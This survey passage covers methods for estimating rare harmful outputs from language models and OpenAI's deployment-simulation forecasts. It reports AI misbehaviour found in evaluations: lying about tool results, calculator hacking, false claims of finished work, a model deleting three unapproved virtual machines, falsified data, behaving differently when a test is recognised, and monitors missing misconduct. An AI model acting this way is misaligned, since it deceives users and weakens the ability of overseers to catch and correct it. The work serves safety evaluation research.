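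Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu tested a new method on the same kind of problem. It applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts, so it can continue towards the event without finding a prompt that causes it.

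The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is usually the safer error in a safety case, but a developer can't rely on a method to overestimate on a new model. Splitting can also fail because it draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary prompts. If the fit is poor far from those prompts, the estimate will be wrong however many levels the method uses.

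A developer can also look for rare errors among ordinary test questions. A model with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes in a million questions and one with 99.999% accuracy makes ten, but a test of a few hundred questions can hardly distinguish the two models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method to learn which versions of a question a model tends to get wrong, samples more of them and reweights the results. It found that models with nearly perfect scores still differed in reliability.

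### Forecasting from a small number of queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a small test, then extrapolate to the much larger number of queries that the model will receive after release. They use extreme value theory, which also underlies the prediction of crashes from near misses. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

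ln Q(n) = −A · n^(−d)

where A and d are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm of Q by the same factor. They fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, which for 1,000 queries run from roughly the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query.

Suppose those two queries have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds, from 6 to 4, and the forecast keeps shrinking it at that rate.

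| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.065 | Forecast |

Every query in this test had less than a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, but a set of a million queries is forecast to include one with about a 6.5% chance of producing it. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest results. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

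To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

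Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a model can calculate in a single step. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or more full answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful, which can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, there is a 99% chance of at least one harmful answer.

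The main weakness, as with near misses on the road, is that a small test may contain no example of a rare type of query that causes most of the harm. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and always drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Forecasts checked against real chatbot use provide separate evidence.

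### The same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues held the question fixed and measured how much the answers varied. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful questions to five open, safety-trained models. They took one greedy answer to each question, then drew 10,000 random answers. A separate model, trained as a judge, decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
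|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged by single answers, but Angell and colleagues found that Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more questions. The last column shows the percentage of questions for which at least one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so a model could reach 74% there and still refuse more than 99.9% of the time.

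To estimate the elicitation probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling with an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The estimates generally matched those from the 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

Ordinary sampling can't check estimates much below that. In 10,000 ordinary answers, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ occurs once on average, and even ten occurrences leave a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison every question that produced no harmful ordinary answers, though importance sampling would be most useful for those questions. Some of their estimates are far below 10⁻⁴, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The experiment doesn't show whether that figure is right or whether the proposal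 distribution missed the most likely kind of harmful answer.

Small changes in wording had a much larger effect than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each question, none meant to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1%. Even a precise estimate for the original wording would be too low by a factor of about 80,000.

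They then split the 7,725 paraphrases at random and used 30% of them to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in the rest. The predictions were accurate. But if they split by paraphrase, as their description suggests, almost every question had versions in both groups. The test would show that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of questions already in the sample, which is easier than predicting the effect of new questions.

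### Events with known probabilities

A tester can't generate enough answers to check an estimated probability of 10⁻⁹ by counting how often the event occurs. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. In their main test, the event was a particular token (roughly, a word) appearing somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

The model calculates a probability for that word at every position, even when it draws a different word. For each ordinary text, Yang and colleagues add up these probabilities until the word first appears. The average of this sum over many texts is exactly the probability that the word appears. A text with ten positions and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each contributes 10⁻⁹, although the word almost never occurs. For the rarest events, the reference values had errors of only about 1%.

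Their estimation method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. They counted how many samples the method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters.

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Samples with the method | Saving in computing cost, including training |
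|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three words in order within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in order within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times dearer) |

For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every length and accuracy shown. Training the copy takes far more compute than drawing a thousand samples from it, so the method is worth using only for rare events.

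These are the best-verified estimates of very rare outputs so far, but the test was favourable because the training was guided by the probability of the target word itself, which predicts the event almost perfectly. Many real failures have no such signal. The savings also fell sharply when the event required three words instead of one, and an agent might need to take dozens of particular steps to cause serious damage.

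A factor of ten is also a wide margin. If a method with this accuracy gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸, the lowest probability a developer could claim is 10⁻⁷, and the developer would first have to argue that the method works as well on real failures as on single words. Yang and colleagues tested only GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, because repeating the estimates for hundreds of events took a lot of computation. With ten-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small.

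They also tested the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which changes a text a little at a time and tends to keep changes that raise a score. It estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events accurately but never reached an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times as much computing.

### Copying promising answers

All of these proposals change the model or the distribution of texts it produces, but Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model. They start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then copy some answers in groups that have few, drop some in groups that have many, and adjust the answers' weights so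 that each group's total weight stays the same. The weighted share of finished answers that show the event is an unbiased estimate of its probability, however the answers are grouped.

A poor grouping can be less efficient than naive Monte Carlo. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue an innocent opening with a toxic story. The probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, based on roughly 13 toxic stories in a million. The best grouping, which used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as naive Monte Carlo. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed over twice as many as naive Monte Carlo, and random grouping needed over five times as many.

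Even with the best grouping, individual estimates varied by about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ either way, more than the probability being estimated. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied by 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples (14,336) would vary by about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Using the altered model was therefore worse than naive Monte Carlo on this problem. The savings that Angell and colleagues reported for harmful questions evidently don't carry over to every model and failure.

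Weighted ensemble sampling showed its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changed. Liu and colleagues collected samples using a strict definition of toxicity, then reused them with a lower threshold, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Three of the four weighted ensembles stayed within about 2% of the new value, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. A proposal designed for the old definition rarely produces the milder cases that the new one includes. A developer whose safety policy is likely to change may therefore prefer samples from the original model, even if they are less efficient at first.

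### Models behind an interface

Most of these methods need the model's weights or activations, which outside testers don't have for the leading commercial models. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. It uses the vocabulary of a small open model to turn random numbers into a prompt, then applies multilevel splitting to those numbers, moving step by step towards prompts that cause worse behaviour.

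The experiments measured how often a model writes far too much, a failure that is costly but easy to grade. The estimated probability of an answer of 20,000 tokens or more was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts. With that many, naive Monte Carlo would have found about one such answer.

The prompts are strings of 40 randomly chosen tokens, not questions that people would ask. When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with a different small model, some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50. For one 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with the other. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They found that RareTrap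 agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

### Real users and long tasks

None of these experiments measures P(x), the frequency of each prompt in real use. Suppose a harmful question has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³. It adds 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate if one user in a thousand asks it, but only 10⁻⁹ if one in a million does. The paraphrase experiment shows that the developer would also have to know how users word the question. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts, but the estimate would then depend on how well that model reproduces rare requests. Reducing the sampling error in e(x) from 50% to 5% barely improves the estimated failure rate while P(x) is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

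Long tasks pose a different difficulty, because the importance weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the proposal raises or lowers each token's probability by about 5%, independently at each step. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy then grows by a factor of roughly e^(0.0025L), where L is the number of tokens. That factor is 1.13 for 50 tokens and about 70 billion for 10,000 tokens, which a software agent can easily write during one task. A developer can limit the growth by altering only a short part of the run, but must know which part matters. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids these ratios, but it requires a way to recognise runs that are likely to fail long before anything goes wrong.

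An agent also uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system. Once the agent has taken an action, the tool's reply has the same probability under the original model and the proposal, so that probability cancels out of the weight. But the proposal is designed to misbehave, so the developer can't responsibly give it access to real systems, such as a live database it might delete. The developer has to build a simulated copy of the agent's surroundings instead, and errors in the simulation carry over into the estimate.

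Angell and colleagues worked with single questions and models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, which would require a simulated user to write the replies. The longest texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments were 50 tokens. No comparable check yet exists of an estimated failure probability for an agent that works for hours.

### Mistakes by the grader

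Every estimate also depends on the grader. Let f be the probability that it flags a harmless answer, and m the probability that it misses a harmful one. If the model's true failure probability is p, the grader will report failures at a rate of

p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers, p, is 10⁻⁶, the grader's false-alarm rate, f, is 10⁻⁴, and the grader catches every harmful answer. The reported rate is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times too high, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. More samples reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. Subtracting f is impractical because the developer would have to know f to within 0.1% to estimate p to within 10%. That takes about a million observed false alarms, and therefore about 10 billion answers already known to be harmless.

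The remedy is to recheck the flagged answers. Among 100 million answers, the grader would flag about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms. At one minute each, a person could check them all in about a month of full-time work. The second check must be very accurate too. If the person wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, 100 of them remain and the estimate is twice the true rate.

Importance sampling needs fewer rechecks, but a single uncorrected false alarm can distort the estimate more. Suppose half of 1,000 draws come from the original model, so that ordinary harmless answers have a weight of about 2. The grader has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of these roughly 500 answers. One mistake adds 2/1,000, or 2,000 times the true failure probability, to the estimate.

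False alarms could also inflate the number of questions counted as having at least one harmful answer in Angell and colleagues' experiment. With 10,000 answers per question, a judge with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge was probably better than that, because it flagged answers to only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. False alarms at that rate could not explain Llama's 74%, but the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

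Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive after release. They add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. A strict definition reduces false alarms but can also exclude real failures.

Missed failures are harder to correct, because rechecking the flagged answers never reveals them. The grader may miss a whole category, such as subtly sabotaged code. If that category makes up nine failures in ten, the reported rate will be ten times too low. A search for better proposals will not find the category either, because it favours answers that the grader flags. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

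A developer can plant known failures among the answers and count how many the grader catches, but this measures the miss rate only for the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant. People can instead check a random sample of the answers that passed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million of the passed answers is a missed failure, they would have to check three million and find no failures, by the rule of three. At one minute per answer, that would take one person about 25 working years.

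## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour checked after release

A company that has already released a chatbot has records of what people ask it, and these are a large sample of the chatbot's operational profile. OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and it has checked some of these forecasts against the model's behaviour with real users after release. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, could check their forecasts only against more queries from the same generator.

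*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains OpenAI's method and evaluates it on three new models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Replaying old conversations

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready. The team picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and cuts each conversation off after that message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team writes grading instructions for each known kind, freezes them and has another model grade every reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compares the rate it finds with the forecast.

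Each replay produces one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But a failure that takes many messages to develop would still be hard to find with one-reply replays, because all the earlier replies come from the old model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from other companies' software. The forecasts describe only the remaining traffic, which may not be the most dangerous part, since someone planning a crime has reason to use a temporary chat.

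The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern the content of replies, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

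### More common or less common

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the nine content categories the test covers and three changes of model, 13 of the 27 rates moved by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the OpenAI test for 7 (54%).

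Half of the difficult prompts' misses come from the extremism category. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change three times, and each prediction counted as a miss. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. The extremism result still shows a weakness of the older test, because a test that every model passes can't show that the next model is worse.

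### Exact rates

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 times too low |
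| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times too high |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. The real rate tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

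Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case. Chance may explain much of the extremism error. The GPT-5.2 sample held about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to only two or three flagged replies, which are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per 100,000. Chance can't explain the error for calculator hacking, which had a real rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

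Across 60 forecasts for the three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the behaviours differ in frequency by a factor of more than a hundred, so any method that can tell common ones from rare ones will have a high correlation. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate is the same as it was for GPT-5.2. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

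The registered test gave a similar answer. It scored each forecast p against the observed share q with

−[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average than the assumption of no change. If the two methods were equally good, an average at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time. The forecasts that the team registered before the release did no better, at 64%.

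Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But this comparison favours simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't know before release which categories these will be. On the fairest reading, simulation can warn of a large change, which the old rates can never do, but it adds error where rates change little.

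Simulation gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories, and an average this favourable to simulation would occur by chance about 5% of the time. To turn the prompt scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The team corrected a mistake in the fitted rates after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmed.

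The scoring formula gives the most weight to common behaviours. A 2.5-fold error on made-up facts adds more to the simulation's penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking does. If a developer forecast one catastrophe in a billion conversations when the true rate was one in 10 million, the penalty would be about 3,000 times smaller than the penalty for made-up facts. A good average score on ordinary misbehaviour is therefore no evidence that the same method can forecast catastrophes.

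### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use or because users start to ask for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / real rate)

The first factor on the right measures the change in traffic, because the model and the simulation are the same on both sides. The second measures the error in the simulated environment. In Zhao's formula for the failure probability, the first is an error in P(x) and the second is an error in e(x).

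The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed it. This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But, as with driving simulators, comparing the simulation with real use can't reveal a fault that affects only very rare failures.

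The traffic also changes while a model is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues had drawn conversations from a long period and now suggest using only the most recent ones. They add that OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not explain all of the variation.

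### Simulated tools

In one task, a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program, and nobody can restore every outside system to its state when the original task ran. Neither an unreleased model nor a proposal designed to misbehave may use live systems.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, so it could return the same result for the same command. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how tools had responded in other conversations, and read from network services without changing anything.

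To measure realism, they showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. In two later tests with a newer model as judge, the simulated version passed as real only about 42% of the time. A judge that compares typical runs may also miss an error that matters in one task in 10,000, such as a simulated permission system refusing a dangerous command that the real one would have allowed.

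A more direct check compares simulated rates of misbehaviour with known ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 gave rates that matched the real ones just about within the margin of error.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated in April that 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that nobody could fairly score the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had since changed too much.

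The July forecast for the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, was 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000, an apparent improvement of more than sixfold. The same report found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the difference probably comes from the measurement. Such a forecast means little without the exact grader and software that produced it, and a developer has to keep both so that the forecast can be checked later.

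For this reason, OpenAI now mainly compares one simulation with another. It predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content from Sol than from GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. Calculator hacking, which the GPT-5.4 forecast had underestimated 21-fold, did not appear in the simulation of Sol. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. This replay tests the simulated environment but not the effect of new traffic.

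The forecast for coding tasks inside OpenAI has had a rough check. In simulation, Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of the company's real traffic then showed an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had allowed it to delete, so it deleted work from three others without asking. The check was not fully independent because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of Sol.

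For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the absence of severity 4 flags shows with 95% confidence only that the monitor would flag such actions in fewer than one task in 18,000.

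The monitor can also miss misbehaviour. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, it correctly rated nearly all of 21 real severity-3 cases. But when OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases in that category as severity 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a new kind of serious misbehaviour. The monitor also relies on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. This difference may explain part of the fall from 73 to 34.

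### How often models recognise the simulation

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

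| Conversations | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times of real use | Within 2.6 times of real use |
| Tests for scheming or cheating | At least 98.9% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Tests of ability | At least 98.9% | None found | At least 0.84% |

Many of the traditional tests were recognisable as tests because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

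Replayed chats thus passed as real with GPT-5.2, but the evidence for coding tasks is weaker. In the simulation for the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several older models had produced that traffic, so Astra may mention tests more often in real use as well. It may also notice flaws in the simulated tools. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it includes no real traffic from Astra.

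OpenAI considers the realism test more informative and notes that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in simulated and real traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

### Public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used the public data to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a category,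 they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts from public chat data were much less accurate for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times larger than in other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

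Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. A GPT-5.4 judge checked 10,000 replies from each model for any misaligned behaviour. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with results from Petri, a tool from the rival developer Anthropic that generates test conversations about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure why. Both methods may detect a real tendency towards dangerous behaviour, or both may mostly measure ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They could not check whether the rates were right for the other companies' models because they had no access to those companies' traffic, but the companies could check this against their own records.

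Tests with invented situations can't replace checking forecasts after release. Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. To estimate a failure rate in real use from that 0.17%, OpenAI would also need to know how often such tasks come up.

### Rare failures

If a million replayed conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three in a million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 300 failures daily. The bound holds only for conversations like those in the sample and for failures that the grader detects.

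The bound is weaker for failures that nobody has thought of. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that their audit would notice any that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Under those assumptions, finding nothing rules out new kinds with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000, about seven times the figure that the rule of three gives for a single known kind. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

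OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a million replays.

Williams and colleagues propose finding such failures with stratified sampling, which here is importance sampling applied to the choice of conversations. The developer sorts old conversations into groups by how risky they look, replays many more from the risky group, and then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of the traffic.

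Suppose a chatbot fails in one of every 10 million conversations, and 90% of the failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations that a classifier marks as risky. The developer replays 500,000 conversations marked as risky and 500,000 others.

| Group | Share of traffic | True failure rate | Failures expected | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.1% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 | Estimated at about 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
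| Ordinary | 99.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | Bounded at 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

This works very well as a search: the developer finds about 45 failures to study and repair, where a million ordinary replays would probably have found none. But the upper bound on the overall rate is now about 6 × 10⁻⁶, twice the bound from a million ordinary replays without a failure, because only half of the replays tested the ordinary group, which makes up nearly all of the traffic. Lowering that group's bound to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million replays without a failure.

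The developer can claim a lower rate only by showing that the classifier marks most of the conversations that lead to failure. Testing it on known cases can't show this for a new kind of failure, which may begin with a harmless-looking request to tidy up some files. Planting failures to test a grader has the same limitation.

Sorting conversations also doesn't help if the model has a tiny chance of failing on every prompt. The developer then has to alter the model, as Angell and colleagues did, or replay each conversation many times. When a new model can do something that its predecessor could not, the old records contain few or no requests for it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling would not be enough for dangers from such new abilities, and that developers need other tests for them.

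## Models that recognise tests, and tests that reached real systems

Tests for new dangers usually put a model in an invented situation, and the model can often tell, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all the traditional tests in OpenAI's replay study. Clues that it is being tested can change what a language model does next, whereas a car's brakes work the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring them. A test can therefore run the actual model on a realistic task and still give the wrong answer about how it behaves in real use.

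### The weight of a clean record

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure probability at 3 in 10,000. Now suppose the model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The 9,900 recognised tests would have produced no failures however dangerous the model is in real use, so only the other 100 provide evidence. The bound rises to 3 in 100. The developer would need a million tests without a failure to get back to 3 in 10,000.

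Recognition may also make failures rarer without preventing them, or make them more common. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, and q its failure probability when it takes a situation to be real. In recognised tests, let it fail with probability kq. The average failure probability over all tests is then q · [(1 − a) + ak], and after n clean tests the rule of three gives

q ≤ 3 / (n · [(1 − a) + ak])

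| Share of tests recognised (a) | Failures in recognised tests, relative to real use (k) | Weight of 10,000 clean tests | 95% bound on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1,090 | 0.28% |
| 99% | 2 | 19,900 | 0.015% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | None |

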